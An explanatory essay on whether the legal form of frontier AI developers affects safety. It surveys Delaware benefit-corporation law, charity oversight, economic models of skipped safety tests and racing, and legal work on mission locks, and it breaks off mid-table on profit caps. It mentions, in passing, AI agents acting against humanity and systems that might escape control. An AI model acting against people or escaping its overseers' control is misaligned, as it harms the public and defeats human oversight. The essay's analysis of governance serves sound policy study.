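# Does the legal form of an AI developer affect safety? Non-profits, companies, universities and states

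## The types of AI developer and what counts as a safety outcome

Frontier developers, the organisations whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, come in several legal forms. Most are investor-owned companies. At two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, a charity or a trust picks all or most of the directors. Universities, non-profit institutes and governments also train models, generally on much smaller budgets.

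Legal form is part of the AI safety debate because a model can harm people who neither own the developer nor buy from it. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) describe harms ranging from bad health advice to a single user, through disinformation and surveillance, to weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that act against humanity. Managers who answer only to investors may spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Some founders have therefore tried a mission lock, a legal device that makes it hard for owners or managers to abandon a stated purpose.

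Three questions help tell the forms apart: who chooses the directors, who may take the surplus (income left after costs), and who can go to court if the people in charge betray the organisation's purpose. Labels are a poor guide because one developer can fit several.

### Companies with shareholders

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and take the surplus, as dividends or as a rising share price. The directors owe a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for a given beneficiary or purpose) to the company and its shareholders, who can sue over a breach. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the norm is that shareholders' returns prevail when safety and profit conflict. But in practice, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out, courts defer to directors' business judgment, so a board that delays a model on safety grounds can usually defend the delay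 as good business. Nobody can sue the board for neglecting the public, because the company never promised the public anything.

Founder voting control keeps this arrangement but lets the founder win the votes. The clearest example is SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, ordinary shares carry one vote, Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Musk controls about 85% of the votes. Outside investors share in the surplus but cannot remove him. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* describes terms that also limit their access to the courts by pushing certain disputes into arbitration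 and restricting where shareholders may bring claims. A founder with this much power can put safety ahead of profit or ignore it, and the share structure does not affect which he does.

### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Shareholders still receive the profits and, unless the company arranges otherwise, elect the board. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

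The statute gives no weights for this balance. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could therefore lean heavily towards revenue in every decision and still meet this test. Directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance does not count as acting in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on personal liability.

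Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so users, employees without shares and members of the public have no claim under the statute. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company trades on a national stock exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's worth at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share. At that price, 2% of the company is worth about $22 billion, while $2 million buys roughly 24,000 shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 therefore made it possible for a moderately rich campaigner to sue, though the campaigner would still have to show that the directors failed the lenient test just described.

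Delaware's statute also requires little disclosure. A company must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it to. An analysis in Claims Journal by a scholar of non-profit accountability describes a yearly benefit report to shareholders and the public, which is more than the statute requires.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Until July 2020 this took the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. A simple majority now suffices, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2020). Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that the same reform ended the special appraisal rights that had let dissenting shareholders demand a cash valuation of their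 stock. The reform seems to have been promoted as a way to make becoming a PBC easier, but it made leaving easier by the same amount. A Delaware board must still propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so whoever picks the directors can block the change. xAI, which had incorporated in Nevada, became a benefit corporation (that state's version of the form) in April 2023 and gave up the status thirteen months later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety.

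McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the form as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that statements of purpose, duties and disclosure will do little to restrain it. They argue from the wording of the law, without measurements, but the wording does support their conclusion.

### Charities, and companies under a charity

A non-profit has a stated purpose and no owners. It may earn a surplus, but a legal rule called the non-distribution constraint forbids it from paying that surplus to the people who control it. The rule does not fully prevent such payments. Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, note that a charity may pay its officers reasonable salaries and that no clear line separates a generous salary from a disguised payout. The board typically chooses its own successors.

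A non-profit has no shareholders to hold its board to its purpose, so in most American states that job falls to the attorney general, the state government's chief lawyer. Brody explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that a charity serves an indefinite class of beneficiaries. No single member has a definite share to defend, and if every member could sue, the charity might face endless litigation. OpenAI's stated beneficiary, for example, is all of humanity. American states inherited this arrangement from England, where courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century and the attorney general gradually became the main guardian of charitable assets.

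Attorneys general have strong formal powers over charities. Under the model statute that most states have adopted in some version, an attorney general can stop a charity from acting outside its purposes, remove directors, and ask a court to dissolve the organisation. Charities must often give notice before they merge or sell major assets. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101* explains that attorneys general also review sales of charities, typically hospitals, to for-profit buyers. OpenAI had to reach terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025.

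Mayer, in *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, concedes that oversight under these powers is low, and lists politicised decisions as the other common complaint. He adds that nobody has good data showing much undiscovered wrongdoing, so low oversight may do less damage than critics assume. Courts also defer to charity directors' business judgment, which protects an honest board that misinterprets its mission.

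Private parties have a small part in enforcement. Sugin notes that a charity's directors may sue over breaches of duty, but donors and beneficiaries generally may not. Donors can sometimes get around this rule. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, took his suit against it to a federal jury, which ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

When a charity controls a company, investors buy shares and take most of the surplus, the charity appoints the board, and the attorney general oversees the charity. Foundations in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe own businesses this way. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group PBC and appoints its whole board. The shares determine the Foundation's claim on the surplus, but its control comes from the right to appoint the board, which on paper is complete. An article in Claims Journal confuses the two when it infers from the 26%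 stake that the non-profit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

### Universities, institutes and state bodies

A university or research institute that trains models has no shareholders either. If it is private, its trustees usually choose their successors, and charity law applies. If it is public, a government appoints its leaders or the body that oversees them, and complaints go through administrative courts or the legislature.

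In a state-owned body, officials or a ruler choose the leadership, and any surplus belongs to the state. Who can go to court depends almost entirely on the country. The state also usually regulates AI, so a state developer may have no outside supervisor. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise the related worry that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors.

### The main developers in late 2026

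SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's listing was the larger.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the people in charge | Who may take the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Charity in control of a Delaware PBC | OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board | Shareholders, including the Foundation |
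| Anthropic (US) | Listed Delaware PBC with a trust and founder voting control | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the others | Shareholders |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Part of Google, a for-profit company | Google's parent, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta (US) | Listed company with founder voting control | Mark Zuckerberg, through high-vote shares | Shareholders |
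| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (US) | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas company with founder voting control | Elon Musk | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Mistral (France) | Privately held company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| DeepSeek (China) | Privately held company | Its owners | Its owners |
| Alibaba (China) | Listed company | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Shareholders |
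| Z.ai (China) | For-profit company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Allen Institute for AI (US) | Non-profit institute | Its own board | Nobody |
| EPFL and ETH Zurich, developers of the Apertus model (Switzerland) | Public universities | Swiss federal authorities | Nobody |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | State research body | Government of Abu Dhabi | The state |

Anthropic is the hardest to classify. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trust's majority on the board may not give it final control.

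### Effort, conduct and harm

"Safer" can mean at least three things when people compare these organisations, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

Effort is what a developer puts into safety: money, staff, computing capacity for safety research, and written policies. The most important policy is the safety framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The main merit of effort as a measure is that outsiders can check it fairly easily when developers publish it. But a large safety team may still lose every argument with the product team. Mission statements are even weaker evidence. The Claims Journal piece emphasizes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filing, and treats this as a sign that profit now ranks higher. It may be, but the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board whose authority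 could extend to halting a release, kept its existing role through the restructuring, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Conduct is what the developer then does, including whether it runs the tests it promised, holds back a model that fails them, and tells the public when something goes wrong. Conduct is closer to what matters, but it is harder to interpret. For example, a company may delay a release because the product is not ready and call it caution. Counts of incidents are especially misleading, because a developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither.

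Harm is the injury, loss or damage that follows. It is what people care about most, but it is a poor measure for comparing a dozen organisations. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more complaints than a university model that few people have tried, even if the chatbot is safer per conversation. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that its products contributed to deaths, but the allegations do not establish that the products were a cause. The catastrophes founders feared when they invented mission locks have not occurred, so developers cannot be compared on them.

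### The selection effect

If developers with mission locks turned out to behave more cautiously, the locks might be the cause, or cautious people might be more likely to choose them. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises because different people chose each legal form, not because the form changed their conduct.

In a hypothetical group of twenty developers, ten have cautious founders and hold back six of every ten risky releases, whatever their legal form. The other ten hold back two of every ten. Eight of the cautious founders adopt a lock because they believe in it, and two of the other founders adopt one because it looks good. On average, the locked firms then hold back 5.2 of every ten risky releases and the unlocked firms 2.8. The locked firms therefore look almost twice as careful, even though the example assumes that the lock has no effect.

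Something like this probably happens among real developers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that OpenAI and Anthropic chose their unusual structures because of explicit worries about safety, so the worries came before the structures. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, so the two cases are less independent than they look. Differences in money complicate the comparison further. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to future purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, and no university or institute in the table operates near that scale. If the Swiss universities never release a dangerous model, the reason may be their limited budget more than their charter.

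Following one developer through a change of legal form removes some of this confounding, since many of the people stay the same. Some remains because developers tend to change form when they need capital. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's funding round of late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional structure. If OpenAI's conduct changed after it converted in October 2025, the cause could be the new legal form or the investor pressure that led to it.

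## Economic theory: why ownership could change spending on safety

A customer can tell within a day whether a model writes good code, but not how long its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Economists have studied this kind of hidden quality for decades, mostly in hospitals, nursing homes, schools and prisons. Several argue that ownership changes how much an organisation spends on work that outsiders cannot check.

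### Contract failure

Much of this work starts from Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which tried to explain why non-profits survive in markets for paid services. His answer was contract failure, which occurs when buyers cannot judge what they are getting or bargain over it, so a contract gives them little protection. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) illustrates his argument with a patient who needs a hospital in an emergency and has no time to compare options. A hospital with owners can profit by giving her less care than she paid for. The non-distribution constraint stops the people who run a non-profit hospital from keeping the difference for themselves, so she has some reason to trust them more.

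Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann had treated donors and customers as one group. Contract failure describes well the position of a donor who pays for meals in a distant country and never sees them. In Ellman's view, it only confuses the analysis of non-profits that serve paying customers. Hwang and Lund add that non-profits control Carlsberg, Hershey and IKEA, whose customers can judge a beer, a chocolate bar or a bookcase for themselves.

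These objections weaken contract failure as a general explanation of why non-profits exist. They are less damaging to the narrower claim that the non-profit form helps where quality is hard to observe, and safety testing at an AI developer is much harder to observe than the taste of beer.

### The skipped safety test

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model. A founder first decides whether the firm will be a non-profit. She then sells a product at a price that reflects the quality buyers expect. After collecting the money, she chooses the actual quality, which no court can verify. Lower quality saves money but also brings the founder a non-monetary loss, either a worse reputation or a bad conscience.

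In an ordinary firm, the founder takes the saving from cheating as income. In a non-profit, she can spend it only on perks, such as better offices, longer holidays or lighter work, and she values each dollar spent this way less than a dollar of income. She would feel equally guilty about cheating under both forms, so the smaller benefit leads her to cheat less in a non-profit.

In a made-up example, skipping a safety test saves a developer 100, and an owner-manager and a non-profit manager would both value running the test at 40. The owner-manager keeps the whole saving, so would skip the test. The non-profit manager gets only 30 of benefit from the same saving, perhaps as a larger research budget, so would run it.

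In this example, ownership changes the decision only for managers who value the test at between 30 and 100. A manager who values it at 20 skips it under either form, and one who values it at 120 runs it under either form. The size of the saving also matters. If the non-profit manager always enjoys 30% of the saving, she skips the test once the saving passes about 133. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where skipping a test might let a developer release a very valuable product sooner.

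Glaeser and Shleifer find that high profits also make the non-profit form less attractive to founders, who can benefit from those profits only through perks such as nicer offices, and can enjoy only so many of them. They conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. They also argue that the founder's promise has value only if she cannot later convert the firm and take the profits. American law restricts such conversions, and they consider the promise fairly credible, though they acknowledge that some abuses occur.

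The mechanism depends on how the decision-maker is rewarded, so it does not apply to every mission lock. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation keep their claim on profits, and an owner-manager there still compares 100 with 40. When a charity controls a company, the constraint applies to the charity. If the company's managers hold shares, they still gain from every skipped test, and any restraint has to come from the board. A profit cap weakens the incentive to skip tests only for returns above the cap.

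*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges an earlier step in the reasoning, because running a test takes effort as well as money, and a non-profit manager gets the full benefit of any effort she saves. Suppose skipping the test spares her work she would pay 20 to avoid. Her gain from skipping it rises from 30 to 50, which is more than the 40 at which she values the test, so she skips it. The article concludes that both kinds of firm will cheat and that the non-profit form is no reliable sign of quality. That seems too strong as a general result, since a manager who valued the test at 60 would still run it. But the objection shows that weakening the financial reward for skipping tests is not enough to ensure they are run if the work is tedious and nobody is checking.

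### Private owners and state owners

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares private firms with the state, using prisons as its main example. A government can run a prison itself or pay a contractor, but it can't write down everything it wants in either case. The manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract is too vague to rule out either, so whoever controls the building has the right to decide.

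A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keep all the savings, while the government bears the full loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate a new price, and in the model he gets half of the gain. A state manager needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements. Officials will weigh the lost quality before they approve a cut. But they can also replace her and still use part of her idea, so she has less reason to think of improvements.

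In the model, c′ is the money saved by one more unit of cost-cutting effort and b′ is the quality lost. The best stopping point for society is c′ − b′ = 1, where the net gain just covers the effort. The private contractor ignores b′ and continues until c′ = 1, so he cuts costs too much, while the state manager cuts them too little. Both put too little work into improving quality, and the state manager never puts in more than the contractor. Private provision therefore always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse.

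Hart and colleagues found that prisons fit their theory reasonably well. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less and hired less qualified ones. The main accreditation body had 463 standards for prisons, but these typically required a written policy without specifying its contents. A law that required AI developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide its contents would have the same gap.

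The evidence on quality was thin. In a fifteen-month comparison in Tennessee, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

The model probably gives no clear answer on whether private firms or the state should develop frontier AI. Hart and colleagues favour private firms for building weapons, because innovation matters a great deal there and a government can specify how a weapon must perform. They favour the state for prisons, where cutting costs can do serious damage that no contract prevents and there is less to invent. Frontier AI combines the value of innovation with damage that is hard to prevent by contract. They admit that their results give no clear answer for schools, which have a similar mixture.

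Hart and colleagues assume that the quality lost by a cost cut is never worth more than the money saved. For AI, this assumption favours private ownership too much. If skipping a test leads to a severe accident, the loss could be thousands of times the saving. Without the assumption, the case for state ownership becomes stronger, so long as officials act for the public. Hart and colleagues also consider officials who do not. Corrupt politicians privatise too much because they can extract larger bribes from a sale, while politicians who owe favours to unions keep too much in state hands.

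They also think state control is plainly better for the armed forces. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late. A government worried about a privately owned AI system could face the same delay.

Hart and colleagues assume that state managers have weaker incentives because they are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes the weaker incentives to softer budgets, meaning that a government is more willing to cover overspending at an organisation it controls. If so, a state laboratory on a strict budget might cut corners much as a company does.

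### Harm to strangers

In nearly all of these examples, the person who suffers from skimping deals with the organisation in some way. Glaeser, writing separately, notes that the non-distribution constraint can help a firm commit not to cheat "donors, customers and workers". A severe AI accident, however, could mostly hurt people who are none of these, and who therefore cannot pay more for a safer model or take their business elsewhere.

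Suppose the skipped test protects only strangers, and the manager valued it at 40 only because she wanted to keep customers happy. She now values the test at zero, so she skips it even though she gains only 30 from doing so under the non-profit form. The constraint reduces what she gains by doing harm, but it gives her no reason of her own to prevent it. The theory therefore holds for third parties only if managers already care about strangers, or fear for their reputation among people who do.

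In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder accepts the limits of a non-profit because buyers pay more for quality they can trust. If buyers place no value on the safety of strangers, the model's condition for choosing the non-profit form is never met, however kind the founder is. A kind founder can run the test in an ordinary company and still keep the remaining profit as cash. The basic model therefore cannot explain why anyone would set up an AI charity for the benefit of humanity.

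Donors may be part of the explanation. In an extension of the model, Glaeser and Shleifer show that unrestricted gifts improve quality at a non-profit but not at an ordinary firm. The non-profit's manager already has her perquisites, so extra money tempts her less. Bilodeau and Slivinski study a public good, which is closer to the safety of strangers than a hospital bed is. They find that when people are willing to give towards such a good, a founder gains by accepting the non-distribution constraint because it brings in larger gifts. OpenAI started with donors. But in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, donations fall one for one as a non-profit finds other income, and frontier developers are now funded by investment and sales.

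Founders may also want a lock because they distrust whoever will succeed them. These models leave out that motive, since their manager never retires, sells or loses a vote. It is a sensible reason to want a lock, but it is unrelated to reassuring customers.

Hwang and Lund, who open with the example of Anthropic, are more hopeful. They argue that a clear purpose can partly substitute for shareholders, because it directs managers and motivates staff. In the skipped-test example, purpose would raise the manager's 40, whereas the non-distribution constraint lowers her 100. This could protect strangers if the purpose is about them. However, Hwang and Lund set out to explain why such organisations succeed as businesses, and their measures of success (better products, better workplaces or longer survival) do not cover harm to outsiders. They also concede that this success is hard to quantify and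 that part of their evidence is anecdotal.

### The race model

Each manager so far has made her decision without looking at competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model what happens when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
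2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

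The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one of n teams reduces its safety level slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by the maximum capability, and each extra win is worth the team's safety level times its enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction only adds risk. The gain and loss balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and n. If this value is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

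Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
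| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility both raise the danger. So does knowledge of capability, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions that she might otherwise have kept. Danger falls when capability matters more relative to risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 2, for example, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capability would both take full precautions. More teams can reduce the danger in one case, however, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own.

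Under this scoring rule, a single cautious developer can lose to a less capable rival. A developer with a capability of 0.9 that takes full precautions scores −0.1. A rival with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.3 and wins, and its AI has a four-in-five chance of causing a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, so they do not solve a race with one cautious team, but their rules are enough to work it out. If two teams know nothing about capability and one always takes full precautions, a rival with enmity 1 does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The cautious team loses two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12% because the rival does not need to skip as many precautions to win. With four such rivals, the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%, because the four still race one another and settle at a safety level of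 about 0.25. The cautious team almost never wins.

Ownership could affect a developer's enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning. Investors lose returns when a competitor wins, so an investor-owned developer may have high enmity. A charity that exists for humanity should, in principle, value a rival's safe success as much as its own, which means an enmity of zero. Even so, it may not take full precautions, because against four reckless rivals it serves humanity better by cutting its own safety somewhat so that it sometimes wins. Under the same rules, it would choose a safety level of about 0.4. The risk is then about 76%, slightly higher than if the charity had committed itself to full precautions, because its rivals respond by cutting safety a little more.

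A mission lock might therefore do some good even if the developer that adopts it loses the race, but only if there are few rivals and they know about the lock and believe it will hold. Armstrong and colleagues put more hope in mergers, which would reduce the number of teams, and in trust and shared research, which would reduce enmity between them.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of the *AI arms race* suggested that developers need some safety just for their systems to work in the real world. That is fair for ordinary reliability, which customers notice, but less convincing for tests of rare and catastrophic failures. Developers also release many AI models and can learn from an accident that falls short of catastrophe.

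### How large the effect might be

These models show how ownership could change spending on safety, and under what conditions, but not by how much. The size of the effect depends on quantities nobody has measured at AI developers, such as how much a manager gains from skipping a test and how much she cares about strangers. It also depends on what else restrains her. Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, competition and outside certification as substitutes for the non-profit form. Diamond sellers, for instance, rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, which is itself a non-profit. If AI models were certified well, the developer's legal form could make little further difference to safety.

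Glaeser and Shleifer warn that quality will be hard to measure even in industries with plenty of data. If a court cannot verify quality, a researcher probably can't either, and they suggest this may be why some studies of hospitals had trouble finding any difference. They may be right, but this also makes their theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a finding of no difference by saying that the researcher looked at the wrong kind of quality.

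Their model also has a selection effect: under most conditions, the founders who care most about quality choose the non-profit form. Suppose that every founder who values the safety test at 40 sets up a non-profit and every founder who values it at 20 sets up a company. Turning the non-profits into companies would end all testing, but turning the companies into non-profits would add none, because their founders would still skip a test they value at 20 to gain 30.

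## Legal scholarship: why a mission lock may fail to bind

In the economic models, whoever has the legal right to make a decision actually makes it. Several legal scholars doubt that this holds at an AI developer, where a board can have every formal power and still depend on other people's money and computers. Weiss develops this doubt most fully in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). He asks whether governments should encourage or require mission locks, and whether they should intervene when a developer weakens one. He thinks either policy makes sense only if locks lead to safer decisions at many startups and the harm they prevent outweighs the innovation society loses.

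He argues from theory and research on ordinary startups rather than from the records of OpenAI and Anthropic, because two firms are too few to separate the effect of a structure from the effects of each firm's other peculiarities. This approach can show how a mission lock might fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often locks fail.

The best-known defence of mission locks is *Not for Private Gain*, a series of open letters in 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories of the first letter, who included leading AI researchers and at least three Nobel laureates, asked both officials to block OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the business.

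### Power without votes

Informal control is power that comes from supplying money, computing capacity or key staff rather than from votes or legal rights. Venture capitalists gain it by paying in instalments. A startup that has spent its last round of funding needs another, and if its existing investors refuse, new investors will wonder why. The existing investors can therefore make an early release a condition of more funding, even if they have no vote on releases. A founder whom investors and staff regard as irreplaceable can also exert informal control by threatening to leave.

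A cloud company can use computing capacity in the same way. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, note that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board, and that much of its investment came as cloud computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter that predates OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. All these scholars treat the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 as the main example of informal control.

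Weiss adds a numerical example in which a startup's overseer cares only about the good of society. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The startup's only investor, who doesn't care about society, threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product at once, without the feature.

| Value to society without / with the feature | Overseer free of pressure | Overseer under the threat | Investor in charge |
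|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | Cancels: 0 | Cancels: 0 | Releases: −15 |
| −5 / 5 | Adds feature and releases: 5 | Cancels: 0 | Releases: −5 |
| 5 / 15 | Adds feature and releases: 15 | Releases without feature: 5 | Releases: 5 |

Weiss compares the overseer with and without pressure, and finds that the threat leaves society worse off by 5 in the second row and 10 in the third. He is right that an honest overseer may give in, since a useful product with some avoidable risk is better than a bankrupt company. But he leaves out the last column, which follows from his assumption that the investor ignores harm to society. That column matters for choosing between legal forms. Compared with a company that the investor runs, the lock leaves society better off by 15 in the first row and 5 in the second, and makes no difference in the third. Even under maximum pressure, the overseer blocks both harmful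 releases.

The example also assumes that the investor will carry out the threat, although this would destroy his investment. If the overseer had publicly promised never to release without the feature, the investor would have to choose between a delayed product and nothing, and might well pay for the delay. Weiss believes that only a "fundamentalist" about safety could resist all pressure, and that such a person would harm society by blocking useful products. In his example, however, that harm occurs only if the investor isn't bluffing. A threat is more believable when the people making it have somewhere else to go, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

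### Staff and suppliers with shares

Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the prisons model, and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. A bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to make more money by doing more harm. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, does not feel responsible for it, and sells. Boards that want to stay in control learn to drop the commitments before a bidder appears.

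*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this threat while they were still private and had no scattered shareholders to fear. Meanwhile, they gave large stakes to staff and cloud suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders" because they want the profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable employer that takes few risks. OpenAI's staff, however, owned shares in a company whose valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which gave them a strong reason to prefer growth. Now that Anthropic is listed, it could also face the threat from scattered shareholders, although a hostile bidder would struggle to get past its trust and its founders' votes.

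The chapter and Weiss therefore disagree about how far better pay could solve the problem. If staff and suppliers turn against the mission because they hold shares, a developer can pay them differently. The chapter suggests share awards that grow when the company meets safety goals, and cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the stakes of everyone who pushed them to do so. It concedes that safety is hard to measure, that such awards typically pay out after three years while some dangers may take decades to appear, and that few investors would buy the debt. On Weiss's account, even a perfect pay scheme would not fully solve the problem, because a cloud company with no shares may still want early access to the technology and can switch off the computers.

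### What overseers can know

A lock also needs overseers who make better decisions than the insiders they overrule. Managers may release a dangerous product because they profit from it or because they misjudge the danger. Overseers with no financial stake reduce the risk of greed, but Weiss argues that they can increase the risk of error. Founders have spent months or years on the technology, and even a well-qualified director who sees it mainly at board meetings will rarely catch up.

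How much this objection matters depends on the product. If an AI system selects targets for nuclear missiles, anyone can see what a failure would mean, but judging whether the system might escape control takes technical skill. A music recommender may have simple code, but noticing that it could reinforce cultural prejudice takes some knowledge of society. Weiss thinks that founders could be the better judges of something like the missile system, despite their interest in profit. Frontier models probably resemble the missile system more than the music recommender, so the objection is serious for them.

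But the mistakes he expects are worse for business than for safety. A suspicious overseer may block a product that the founder correctly says is safe, but has no reason to doubt a founder who says a product is dangerous, because that founder is arguing against his own interest. So an ignorant and suspicious overseer will tend to be too cautious. It is more worrying if the overseer trusts a founder who is wrong or not candid. The lock then fails, but the result is no worse than if the founder had decided alone.

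Roberto Tallarita raises a different problem in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which Weiss quotes. He accepts that directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to follow investors' wishes, but asks whether they are any more likely to choose what is best for society. Protecting directors from investors does not determine what will guide their decisions instead.

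Fan and Nguyen believe that the replacement at OpenAI was partly ideological. Some of its directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fan and Nguyen argue that the movement's concern for the far future sometimes led the board to neglect problems critical to the company's success, and that like-minded directors brought too narrow a range of views. The first criticism is about commercial success, which the board was designed to put second. The narrow range of views is more relevant to safety, since directors who share assumptions are likely to miss the same dangers.

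*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers another explanation, which it describes as speculative. The board may have been so remote from daily work that it could not foresee how staff and Microsoft would react when it fired Altman. If so, the directors needed to know who would side with whom, and more technical knowledge would not have helped.

### Profit caps and side payments

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI also capped the profits that investors and staff could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. The aims included sharing the wealth if OpenAI succeeded and making investors and staff less inclined to put profit ahead of safety.

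A cap can work in either direction. Take an investor who has a claim on a developer's whole value, with a cap of 100:

| Choice | Average payout without a cap | Average payout with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a tested product for a certain 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rush out an untested product, with a 20% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing | 200 | 20 |
| Delay for safety work, then sell for a certain 300 | 300 | 100 |

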